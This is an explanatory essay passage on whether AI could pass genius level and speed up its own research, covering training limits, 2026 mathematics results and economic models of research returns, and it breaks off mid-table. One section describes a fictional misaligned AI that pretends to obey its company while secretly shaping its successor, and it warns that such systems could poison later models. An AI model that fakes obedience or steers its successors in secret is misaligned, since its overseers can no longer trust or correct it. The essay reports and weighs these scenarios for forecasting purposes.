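Most of Amodei's examples of slow work come from biology, but AI research involves no cell cultures, laboratory animals or clinical trials. A researcher can change a program, run it and see within hours or days whether it works better. If an AI can also do the thinking quickly, the whole cycle gets much shorter. The critics are right about this, and Amodei's footnote 10 doesn't contradict them.

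However, AI research also involves some waiting, because training a leading model can take three months or more. Suppose a new generation takes a year, with nine months of research followed by three months of training. Even if AI did the research instantly, training would limit a company to at most four generations a year. That limit is hard to reconcile with a year's worth of progress every five weeks, a figure that assumes no such bottleneck.

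A company could get around some of this by continuing to improve a model after the main training run, finding ways to train in less time, or making each generation a bigger advance on the last. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far these methods can go.

Computing power for experiments may be a tighter limit. The more chips a company uses to run its AI researchers, the fewer are left for testing ideas. The limited data suggest that software alone couldn't cause an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. But small experiments can sometimes predict results at a larger scale, though nobody knows how well this will work for future systems.

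Amodei's worry about missing data also applies, but more in some fields than in others. In mathematics and programming, a model can attempt a problem, check the answer and learn from the result, so it can produce much of its own training data. AI research is partly like this, since an AI can test whether a change makes training more efficient. In biology, the model may have to wait for laboratory results to learn whether it was right. AI could therefore far surpass the best humans in AI research and mathematics while staying much closer to their level in biology.

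Amodei's other limits matter less here. Chaotic systems such as orbiting stars have little to do with training a model. No law requires new algorithms to go through three-phase trials before use, though people could still choose to slow the work down. Chan and colleagues accept that physical limits must eventually push *r* below 1, but they say nobody knows how much AI could improve before then.

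Even if AI gets far past genius level, Amodei could still be right that experiments and trials would slow biology down. Some of his critics think a superintelligence would get around these delays. In the LessWrong discussion of Amodei's 2024 essay, one critic expects energy production to grow more than ten-billion-fold by 2035 if AI surpasses top human experts in 2027 and whoever is in control then goes as fast as possible.

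That would be about a million times as much energy as all the sunlight that reaches Earth, so most of the equipment would have to be in space. For this to happen, AI research would have to speed itself up, and AI would also have to learn to build enormous amounts of machinery within eight years. Someone could accept all five premises above and still think this is far too fast.

### Would the AIs themselves hold back?

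The argument assumes that nobody stops the process. A commenter on Amodei's 2024 essay, who works at Anthropic, suggests that the AIs themselves might stop it, not just the governments or companies that people usually have in mind. If researchers have aligned the genius-level AIs, so that they want what people intended them to want, the same methods still might not work on much smarter systems. A slight error in passing on human values might be tolerable after one step of improvement but dangerous after ten.

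Aligned genius-level AIs would understand this risk and refuse to design a successor they couldn't align. AI would then stay near genius level until they solved alignment, which could take even them a long time. In a milder version of this argument, they can align each successor, but the extra care slows every step.

If the AIs held back from building anything smarter, the number of geniuses could still grow. Making the same model run more efficiently shouldn't change its values much, so the AIs might keep doing that. Ability would then plateau near genius level without having reached a limit on intelligence.

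For the plateau to last, every leading developer would have to be equally careful. Another commenter objected that this would take unprecedented international coordination, because the technology would be valuable to armies and businesses. If one company's genius-level AIs refused to go further, its managers might train a less scrupulous model, or a rival might overtake it. The Anthropic employee thought one developer or alliance could get far enough ahead to make the others slow down.

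A misaligned AI would also have some reason to hold back from building a successor, since the successor might not share its goals either. In *AI 2027*, a misaligned system called Agent-4 decides to go ahead, and pretends to obey the company while it prepares to shape its successor, Agent-5. Chan and colleagues warn that real misaligned AIs could also "poison" the development of the models that follow them.

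The Anthropic employee doesn't seem to count on a long delay. They first gave odds of 30 to 40% that extreme technologies, such as structures that capture most of a star's light, would arrive within five to ten years of powerful AI. After more thought, they put the odds of similarly extreme change within a decade at 50 to 60%.

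## Does anything hold AI near the level of the best humans?

If some limit on ability lies close to the level of the best human scientists, AI can't pass that level soon after reaching it. The human brain gives little reason to expect a limit there. Evolution had to fit the brain through a birth canal and power it with about 20 watts, and a data center has neither constraint. The usual argument for a limit is that AI gets its skill from people, so perhaps it can't become much more skilled than they are. Companies train AI on human writing and have people grade its work, and on many important tasks no computer program can tell a good answer from a bad one.

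Such a limit would come from the training method, so it might last only until someone found a better one. But companies expect to reach genius level with roughly today's methods, so it matters whether those methods would stall there.

### Learning from human text

A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people. Developers then often train it to imitate examples of expert work. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons on this later training, a model that imitates an expert can at best become as good as the expert. It learns which steps the expert took but not why they were good, so it can't tell when a different step would be better.

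One reply, made by Eliezer Yudkowsky, is that predicting text can be harder than writing it. A physicist who reports a measurement only has to copy down a number. To predict that number before reading it, a model would need to know whatever the experiment taught the physicist. So the goal of predicting human text doesn't limit a model to human ability. But predicting things like the measurement may be far too hard for a real model to learn.

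One reply, supported by experiments, is that a model learns from millions of people who make different mistakes. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could play chess better than everyone it had learned from. They started with about a billion games from the website Lichess and trained three small models only on players rated up to 1,000, 1,300 and 1,500, respectively. The models received the moves and result of each game as text, without a board or the rules.

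Such a model gives each possible next move a probability. It can choose moves in proportion to those probabilities, which copies the whole mix of players, or nearly always choose the most probable move. The models beat the players they had learned from only when they played the second way. Playing this way, the 1,000 and 1,300 models both reached a rating of about 1,500, which Zhang and colleagues measured in 300 games against the chess program Stockfish. A player rated 1,500 can expect to score about 95% against one rated 1,000.

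Choosing the most probable move works like a vote. Suppose 30% of players find the best move in a position, and the other 70% split evenly among ten different mistakes. A model that copies this mix plays the best move 30% of the time, while one that always picks the most popular move plays it every time, because each mistake gets only 7% of the vote. This fails when a mistake is more popular than the best move, so if 40% of players made the same mistake, the model would make it every time.

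The 1,500 model did not exceed a rating of 1,500. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1,000 plays like a 1,500 player who makes many random errors, but that random errors don't explain the gap between 1,500 and 2,000 players in the same way. The stronger players' moves also varied less, so there were fewer differing mistakes for averaging to cancel out. If the same is true outside chess, averaging helps a model less when its teachers are the best in the world than when they are mediocre. Zhang and colleagues say their result is not evidence that a model could find solutions beyond human experts.

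In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied two other ways for a model to outdo the people it copies. They had simulated experts write about a world of fictional people and places, so that no model could already know the facts. They first repeated the averaging result. A model trained on the writing of 100 experts, who each got only 20% of the facts right and made different errors, answered more than 80% of questions correctly.

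A model can also learn whom to believe. In another experiment, each expert knew only 10% or even 1% of the facts, but wrote mostly about what they knew. With enough experts, the model got nearly everything right. This would hold even if non-experts shared the same misconceptions, as long as they rarely wrote about them.

The hardest test used questions that none of the experts could answer. For example, one expert might know which town a composer was born in, and another might know which river runs through the town, but nobody knows which river runs through the composer's birthplace. A model answered 34% of such questions correctly, compared with 20% for simple guessing rules. When it could write out the intermediate step, it answered more than 60% correctly.

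Learning whom to believe would make a model as good as the best chemist at chemistry and the best lawyer at law, but no better. Connecting what different experts know could let it surpass them, because some discoveries need facts that no single scientist has. Abreu and colleagues note that their framework leaves out the discovery of new skills. So a model that learned only by copying people might well end up near genius level across many fields, with some extra ability to connect them. That would look a lot like the plateau some readers thought Amodei was predicting.

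### Grades from people and from programs

AI companies train models with reinforcement learning as well as copying. A model that learns by trial and reward can find methods that no one showed it.

But if people judge whether a model has succeeded, their judgment may again limit how good it can get. Suppose a model drafts two plans for a fusion reactor, and the best physicists can't tell which would work. They can only reward the plan they find more convincing, so more training would make the model's plans more convincing without making them better.

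Judging a result is often much easier than producing it. A weak chess player can see who won a game between two grandmasters. Where a program can do the checking, by running code or verifying each step of a proof, no person has to judge the result, and the reward does not depend on what humans can achieve.

*Compete Then Collaborate* (2026) compared two ways of training a coding model on the same programming problems. When the model learned to copy solutions by Claude, Codex and Grok, its score on new competition problems fell from 5.9% to 2.9%. When it tried the problems itself and a program rewarded correct answers, its score rose from 5.9% to 7.4%, and at one point to 8.8%. These percentages would fit a test of only 68 problems, in which case the rise to 7.4% was one extra problem solved. The evidence against copying is stronger, because models of two sizes each did worse on easier problems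 after copying any one of those three systems.

A model can set its own exercises. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) describes a small model that proposed tasks for itself, with a program interpreter supplying the right answers. This roughly doubled its accuracy on a new exam. A related method did not clearly help with larger software tasks. A model solved an average of 23 out of 46 after training, compared with 20 before, a difference that could easily be chance. A larger model didn't improve after two rounds of learning from its own experience. The amounts of data were small and some of the software failed, so a leading company might do better, but we can't assume that a model can train itself at every kind of task.

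Much of science has no automatic checker. No program can check whether a theory of ageing is right or whether a research question deserves ten years of work, so the training signal has to come from slow experiments or from expert opinion, which may be wrong.

Companies have had some success with tasks that are harder to check. In 2025 an OpenAI model reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. According to Scientific American, the problems require proofs several pages long, while AI had previously done best at problems with short numerical answers. *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, an account of the work from the investment firm Sequoia Capital, presents the result as a sign that reinforcement learning can handle tasks that are hard to verify. But an expert can check an Olympiad proof in an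 afternoon, and checking a theory of ageing takes longer than that.

### How AI passed humans at games

AlphaGo Zero, a program that DeepMind described in 2017, is the best-known case of AI surpassing the best humans without learning from human examples. It was given only the rules of Go, started by making random moves, and learned by playing against itself. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

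DeepMind also trained a similar network on the games of human experts. That network was better at predicting experts' moves, but the self-taught one beat it within a day of training, so learning to play like an expert was different from learning to win.

AI Impacts (2020), a research project on the future of AI, collected estimates of how long AI took to cross the range of human performance at several tasks.

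| Task | Part of the human range | Time AI took |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to superhuman | About 50 years |
| Go | Beginner to superhuman | More than 30 years |
| English draughts | Beginner to superhuman | More than 30 years |
| StarCraft (a computer strategy game) | Beginner to high professional | About 20 years |
| Recognising images | Untrained to trained person | 3 years |

Programs spent most of each period getting from beginner to champion, so the long times give little support to the idea of a plateau. Programs showed no sign of getting stuck once they reached the champion's level. In March 2016 Lee Sedol won one game out of five against AlphaGo, and by late 2017 no human had a realistic chance against the best programs. Image recognition also kept improving for at least five years after it matched trained people, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance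 range in ImageNet* (2020).

Even if nothing holds AI near the level of the best human scientists, slow progress past that level could matter for forecasts. If AI took fifty years to go from the ability of an average scientist to that of the best, it would probably spend several years near the level of the best as it passed. During those years, the world would look much as it would if AI had stopped improving there.

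These times are also rough because researchers tested some programs only against experts. Without earlier tests against beginners, nobody can say when those programs reached beginner level. This is partly why *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, a project that set out to answer AI Impacts' question, turned largely to another subject.

Draughts shows that there isn't always much room to improve on the best humans. Marion Tinsley, the greatest human player, lost only a handful of games in about four decades. In 2007, computer scientists proved that the game is a draw if both sides play perfectly. No program could be much better than Tinsley, because he was already close to perfect. In Go, there turned out to be plenty of room to improve on the champions. Science looks more like Go in this respect, because even the best scientists leave most of the hardest problems in their fields unsolved.

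Games may still be a poor guide to science. Their rules are exact, the winner is clear, and a program that plays itself gets a better opponent whenever it improves. AlphaGo Zero played millions of games against itself in three days at almost no risk, but a medical AI can't run millions of clinical trials. AI's record in games is therefore most useful as evidence about fields where it can practise many times at little expense or risk and learn at once whether it succeeded.

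### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics is such a field, and it also has many problems that no human has solved, so it is the best place to see whether AI stalls at the level of the best humans.

In July 2025, the best AI scored about 5% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of a mathematics test run by the research institute Epoch AI. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. Epoch had corrected the test in between and cut Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43, so the scores aren't exactly comparable, but those changes are far too small to explain the rise. Even a perfect score wouldn't show that AI is better than the best mathematicians, because the people who wrote the problems already knew the answers.

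Problems that nobody has solved are a harder test. Epoch gave GPT-6 Astra a fixed budget and 68 open problems from the list left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and the model solved two. That is a small share, but a year earlier even claimed solutions could turn out not to be new. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reported that the model had only found solutions that mathematicians had already published.

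In May 2026, OpenAI shared an AI-generated disproof of a well-known conjecture by Erdős about distances between points. That summer, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reported results on problems where the main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. OpenAI said each result cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, pointed out that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without getting a result.

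On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, written by a model it hasn't made public. This time it also disclosed how many problems the model had tried, which was about 4,000, according to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) in *On mass-produced math*. OpenAI claims that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%. If the proofs are correct, the model fully solved about 6% of the problems it tried. On average, each result used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

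OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing them because one contained a sign error and the other two relied on that manuscript, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal for work at the edge of mathematics.

About 42% of the main results come with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. Lean can't check whether the statement being proved matches the problem mathematicians wanted to solve, and as of 10 October nobody had confirmed this for the collection. The share with Lean proofs was still about 42% in late November. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious, according to Infobae's *OpenAI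 publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, one of the most important results, was still unchecked. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which relays a *Financial Times* report, quotes a number theorist who doubted that anyone understood it.

Mathematicians have examined some of the larger claims more closely. On 26 October OpenAI said that a model had proved the first half of the Yang–Mills problem, which asks for a rigorous basis for equations that physicists already use. A committee of five outside physicists said on 10 November that it was satisfied. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the committee had checked that the Lean version matched the problem but did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's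 approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a Cambridge-led study of OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the flow of fluids. The study found that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written paper, though its leader thinks the Lean version does solve the problem.

Then on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that independent mathematicians ran it through several checkers the next day, and every step was valid. As of the following week, nobody outside the team had reported confirming that the statement proved in Lean correctly expresses the Riemann Hypothesis, according to Hindustan Times'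 *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*. James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, was 98 or 99% certain the proof was correct.

If most of this is correct, AI has done mathematics that no human had managed to do. It is less clear whether AI has ideas that no human could have. Alpöge chose the approach to the Riemann Hypothesis and steered the work towards a simpler problem he already understood, but he says Claude then "far outpaced me" and supplied key steps. Another mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, has written a 900-page draft proof without AI and had shown it to colleagues months earlier. If his proof is also correct, the problem was within human reach.

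Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the Yang–Mills problem, makes a similar point about that proof. The proof builds on methods that Tadeusz Balaban, a researcher at Rutgers, developed in the 1980s. Witten saw no obvious obstacle in Balaban's programme, though it was very complicated, and believes that "if there had been ten Balabans" it would have been finished by the 1990s. If Witten is right, the AI supplied more expert work, which a country of geniuses would have in abundance, and no single copy had to be smarter than Balaban.

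There are also signs that the model exceeds the best mathematicians. One of the October results is that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros in a certain region. The mathematician Frank Calegari called it a strong intermediate result that no one had imagined proving without also proving the full Riemann hypothesis. The model is already far beyond any individual human in breadth and speed, since no mathematician has ever solved hundreds of open problems across most areas of the subject, let alone at three hours each.

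Leech and colleagues recall that five years ago AI systems struggled with word problems for schoolchildren. AI has therefore crossed most of the human range in mathematics in about five years, compared with fifty in chess, and it hasn't visibly slowed near the top.

### Skills without a proof-checker

Proof checkers like Lean may have contributed a lot to the results in mathematics. *Understanding AI* suggests that the kind of intelligence that can prove the Riemann Hypothesis may not extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and programming. If so, an AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle with practical tasks such as planning a wedding.

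AI can outperform human experts at persuasion, a skill that depends on understanding people and can't be checked with formal proofs in Lean. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, compared AI with people who persuade others for a living or win prizes for it. The AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

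Persuasion is still easier to measure than scientific judgement. A donor knows whether she gave money, but a panel of biologists can be wrong about which theory of ageing is true. Human judgement also doesn't limit how persuasive an AI can become, because the AI is trying to produce a human reaction, and people can be persuaded without being persuasive themselves. AI may have other advantages in persuasion, such as endless patience and quick access to facts, that would help less with deciding what to research.

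The result also makes human grading look less reliable. If AI is better than a debate champion at persuading people, experts who grade its work may reward arguments that merely sound right. Mathematicians already have trouble following what the models write. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague looked up the solution to one of his favourite problems in the October release and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Lean can often check such a proof, but biologists would have to test an equally unintelligible theory of ageing in the laboratory.

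Even in fields without a quick way to check answers, experiments can eventually show which are right. A new drug either helps patients or it doesn't, whatever experts thought of it. In such fields, weak training signals would probably slow AI's improvement past genius level to the speed of the experiments it learns from. AI would stop at that level only if it could learn no more from experiments than human scientists do, and nobody has given a good reason to expect that.

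### Is "genius level" one point?

Kevin Kelly, a technology writer who helped found *Wired* magazine, thinks the idea of passing human intelligence is confused. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 essay on his blog, The Technium, he argues that people wrongly picture intelligence as a ladder, with mice near the bottom, humans higher up and AI about to climb past. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of acorns, which no human can do, but that doesn't make squirrels more intelligent than us. In his view, intelligence is a mixture of many abilities, and no single scale can rank a parrot, a dolphin and a person.

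Kelly also expects trade-offs between abilities. Engineers can't make a machine that is best at everything, so he doubts that one mind could be best at everything. After two centuries of industry, no single machine can outdo an average person at every physical task, even though different machines can beat us at running, lifting and cutting.

Kelly is right that "genius level" isn't one point. AI reached it in chess decades before it did in mathematics, which is a good reason to distrust any forecast that gives a single date for passing it.

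But even if Kelly is right, AI could still far surpass humans at important tasks. Cranes, trains and looms transformed the world even though they couldn't do most of what people can. An AI that was far better than humans at designing drugs would still change medicine, even if it was worse than a child at telling jokes. Companies can also use different systems for different tasks, so no single system has to be best at all of them. The trade-offs may also be milder than Kelly expects, because a company can often make a model good at two things by making it bigger.

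Kelly goes on to ask why humans couldn't already be at the maximum, since everything physical has limits. But a limit can be far above what humans reach. The fastest sprinter, for example, is nowhere near the physical limit on speed. Kelly's own account of the mind also makes it less likely that we are at the maximum. He describes human intelligence as a very specific kind that evolved for survival, in one corner of a vast space of possible minds. It would be a strange coincidence if such a mind were also the best possible one for physics or chemistry, which our ancestors never needed to do.

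An AI's weakest ability can limit what it achieves with its others. If it is brilliant at mathematics and programming but poor at judging which research ideas are worth trying, it will quickly produce a lot of work on the wrong ideas unless a person chooses for it. For an intelligence explosion, the abilities that matter are those used in AI research. An AI that can't plan a wedding could still design its successor, but if it lacked a skill the research needed, progress would have to wait for humans who had that skill.

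## Can AI research speed itself up, or do harder ideas and scarce compute stop it?

If no ceiling keeps AI near the level of the best humans, how soon it passes them depends largely on whether AI can keep speeding up AI research. This feedback loop may instead fade because the easy improvements run out or because companies have too few chips to test their ideas. Economists have begun to study both problems in AI with tools they already used for other industries.

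### A model of the loop

The usual starting point is a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain the growth of whole economies. For AI research it looks like this:

dA/dt = δ Lᵐ A¹⁻ᵇ

A is the level of AI software, and dA/dt is how fast it improves. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant that converts effort into progress. (Most papers write λ for m and β for b, and some write φ for 1 − b.)

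The exponent m accounts for duplicated work. If m is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If m is 0.7, doubling the number makes progress only about 1.6 times as fast, because some researchers try the same things.

The exponent b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing the equation by A gives the growth rate of software, δ Lᵐ A⁻ᵇ, so a team of fixed size improves software by a smaller percentage each year as A rises. Each time A doubles, this growth rate falls by about 30% if b is 0.5 and by half if b is 1.

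So far the researchers are human, and better software doesn't create more of them. Now let AI do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and measure A by how much research labour each chip supplies. Then L = CA, where C is the fixed amount of computing power, and the growth rate becomes

δ Cᵐ Aᵐ⁻ᵇ

Everything here is constant except A. If m is greater than b, software grows faster as it improves, because the extra labour more than makes up for the harder ideas. If m is less than b, growth slows.

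Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2 to the power m − b. With m = 0.7 and b = 0.5, each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last. If b is 1 instead, each doubling takes 1.23 times as long as the last. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months in every case.

| | m − b = 0.2 | m − b = 0 | m − b = −0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 doublings (about a thousandfold) | 2.9 years | 5 years | 15 years |
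| 20 doublings (about a millionfold) | 3.6 years | 10 years | 136 years |

When m − b is 0.2, infinitely many further doublings would take less than four years in total. Software can't become infinitely good, so the model must fail at some point before then, though it might fail only after enormous progress.

When m − b is −0.3, software progress gradually slows, but there is always another doubling to come. In the long run, doubling the time since the start makes software about ten times better. Writers often say that a failed intelligence explosion would "fizzle", which misleadingly suggests that ability would plateau. The model produces a plateau only with a further assumption, such as that a given set of chips has a best possible program and ideas get harder without limit as software approaches it.

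### What past progress suggests

The ratio m/b is *r*, the returns to research effort that Chan and colleagues use. It is 1.4 in the accelerating example and 0.7 in the slowing one.

Economists can estimate *r* while humans still do the research. Software grows at a steady rate only if Lᵐ rises as fast as Aᵇ, so A must grow m/b times as fast as L. If software and research effort have both grown steadily, dividing software's growth rate by that of research effort therefore gives *r*.

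Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson gathered such estimates in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In image recognition, the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every nine months from 2012 to 2022. Epoch AI compared this with the growing number of researchers in the field and estimated *r* at 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software ranged from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic problem.

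The highest estimate of *r* comes from algorithms in general. The typical algorithm for large problems became 28% more efficient each year over several decades, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew about 7% a year. That makes *r* about 4, though Forethought advises readers to treat this number with a lot of caution.

Forethought then adjusts the numbers by judgement. Counting improvements made after a model's main training might double *r*, because they multiply the gains from training. Counting new abilities, which measures of efficiency miss, might double it again. Forethought's best guess for *r* is then 1 to 4. Because some of the past progress may have come from growing computing power, Forethought lowers the guess to between 0.5 and 2 for a company with a fixed stock of chips.

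The adjustments are as large as the measurements, and the final range covers both a marked slowdown and a strong explosion. Even if progress slowed, it could be fast at first. Forethought calculates that if *r* were 0.7 and the first doubling took a month, software would improve about thirtyfold in a little under a year.

Newer estimates haven't narrowed the range much. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates *r* from the number of research papers in each field. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden) uses a value based on image recognition. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares these figures with its own estimate, which concerns the computing power needed to run AI at a fixed level of performance.

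| Source | What improved | Central estimate of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Image recognition | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Epoch AI | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Efficiency of running AI | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Language models matter most here, and they have the highest estimate. But that estimate depends heavily on how one counts research effort. When Ho and Whitfill used OpenAI's records from 2022 to 2025 instead of papers, they found that its spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. They gave computing two-thirds of the weight because it takes about two-thirds of research spending. Software efficiency roughly tripled each year. On a logarithmic scale, where equal percentage changes count equally,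 the calculation is

1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96.

So one way of counting research effort gives 1.89 for language models and another gives slightly less than 1.

Both counts leave out relevant research. A count of language papers misses work from other fields, such as the computer vision research that contributed a lot to the "residual connections" language models use. OpenAI also uses research from universities. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than research at AI companies, so including it would lower the measured growth of effort and raise the estimate of *r*.

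Even with a better count, we wouldn't know whether the model holds in an explosion. Jones built it for economies in which research grows by a few per cent a year, and an explosion would multiply research labour by thousands. The model allows any amount of progress in any amount of time, given enough researchers. Ho and Whitfill object that even infinitely many copies of Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models, couldn't make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would still have to wait for experiments. The economist Philip Trammell has suggested a version of the model that prevents instant leaps, but it is harder to estimate from data.

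### Chollet's objection

François Chollet argued in 2017 that the history of research is evidence against an intelligence explosion, because humanity has put ever more effort into research and made only steady progress. If adding scientists hasn't made science accelerate, adding AIs might not either.

One reply is that, in the model, growing human effort produces steady progress whatever the value of *r*. If the number of researchers grows by 10% a year, software improves by about 7% a year when *r* is 0.7 and by about 14% when *r* is 1.4. The pattern changes only once better software starts to supply the researchers. Progress then slows if *r* is 0.7 and accelerates if it is 1.4. This feedback was absent in fields such as physics, where a better theory didn't produce a proportionate number of new physicists.

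The answer therefore depends on whether progress has been faster or slower than the growth in research effort. Forethought notes that income per person across the whole economy has grown more slowly than research effort, which supports Chollet. Progress in computer chips has been much faster than the growth in effort. Davidson estimates *r* at about 7 for computing hardware historically and about 5 for the chips used in AI, though he may have overestimated both. AI software falls between the economy and chips, with progress close to the growth in effort.

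Chollet makes a good argument against the claim that more researchers must mean accelerating progress. But it doesn't settle whether progress in AI software will accelerate, because the measured returns to research are higher there than in the economy as a whole.

### More copies and smarter copies

The standard model, like Chan and colleagues' calculation, treats a smarter AI researcher as equivalent to several ordinary ones. Tadepalli thinks this is implausible because it implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Radford.

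Tadepalli therefore divides AI research into tasks. In his model, capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work a chip does on those tasks. The tasks depend on one another, so brilliant coding can't fully make up for poor choices about what to code.

Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 human researchers and enough chips for AI to supply the labour of another million, but only on the tasks that AI can do. If AI can do half the tasks, then under Tadepalli's central assumptions the laboratory is about 5.8 times as productive as the humans alone. Unlimited AI labour would raise that only to 5.9, because the humans still have to do the other half, so more copies add little until AI learns new tasks. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the laboratory is about 200 times as productive, and unlimited AI labour would raise that to about 370.

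Learning new tasks isn't enough either. Suppose the laboratory has 1,000 human researchers and its chips can supply only as much labour as another 1,000. Even if AI learns to do every task, the laboratory has the equivalent of 2,000 researchers, so it can never become more than twice as productive. Each new task spreads the same AI labour more thinly. Efficiency gains act like population growth in this model, because they let the same chips do the work of more researchers.

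Tadepalli's condition for an explosion has two parts. Suppose that a 1% rise in A makes AI *e*% more efficient and shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do by *c*%. Let σ measure how well extra work on one task makes up for too little work on another, where 0 means not at all. An explosion then requires both

m*e* > b and m*c* > (1 − σ)b.

When *e* is 1, the efficiency condition is again m > b. The capability condition is easier to meet when σ is close to 1, because the tasks AI can't do then slow the rest less. Neither kind of progress can make up for a lasting shortage of the other.

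Tadepalli combined four estimates of how fast the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance is falling. On average, AI becomes about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while the research staff at the leading companies grows about 2.4-fold. These rates imply returns to research of 1.07, just above the 1 needed for an explosion.

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli used "time horizons" from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. A system's time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do the tasks that the system completes with a 50% success rate. These horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of that growth to software. He assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than its horizon and no longer ones. Under that assumption, each doubling automates about 60%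 of the remaining human work, which gives capability returns of 3.45, well above 1.

The capability estimate rests on weak evidence, even though it looks comfortable. Tadepalli estimated how much research consists of long tasks from the 15 tasks in METR's collection that took people more than four hours. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, unlike much of real research, so an AI that can finish a well-defined eight-hour programming task may still fail at a poorly defined two-hour one.

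Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, each with different values for the uncertain inputs. Both conditions held in 49% of them. Only the efficiency condition failed in 37%, only the capability condition failed in 7%, and both failed in another 7%. He warns that the 49% figure depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs, so it is not the probability of an explosion.

Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations. His four measures of efficiency also give widely different estimates. The efficiency returns would be about 1.36 based on the falling price of reaching a fixed score on a science exam, after allowing for cheaper hardware. They would be 1.15 based on language model training and 1.07 based on image recognition.

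The fourth measure would put them at only 0.10. It comes from researchers who retrained old model designs with and without particular inventions. They explained a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but 2,700-fold of it came from changes whose benefit depends on the size of the model, leaving a gain of about 2.6-fold at any size. If this is the right measure for a company with a fixed stock of chips, an explosion is not possible. Tadepalli gives it a sixth of the weight because it concerns training and he is mainly interested in the cost of running AI.

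Tadepalli's definition of "capability" also limits what we can learn from his model about whether AI would pass genius level. It measures the share of tasks humans can do that AI can do too, so it cannot exceed 100%. An AI that chose research directions better than any human would count only as a more efficient worker at that task, and Tadepalli acknowledges that his model leaves out an explosion driven by such superhuman judgement. As in Chan and colleagues' calculation, an explosion in his model could consist of ever more workers, none better than the best humans.

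### When experiments need chips

Tadepalli also leaves out the computing power that researchers use to test their ideas, which may be the biggest obstacle of all.

How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power, or how easily one can replace the other. Economists write it as σ, as they do for tasks. If researchers' pay rises by 1% relative to the price of computing, a company minimising its costs uses about σ% more computing per researcher. If σ is 0, every researcher needs a fixed amount of computing, so adding researchers without more computing doesn't help. If σ is above 1, careful thought can replace many experiments.

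A common formula combines labour L and computing power K into a single research input, F. With equal weights it is

F = ((K^ρ + L^ρ) / 2)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

At σ = 1 the formula becomes the square root of K times L. The table keeps computing power at 1 and raises labour.

| Labour | Research input at σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
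| 1,000 | 2.0 | 32 | 266 |

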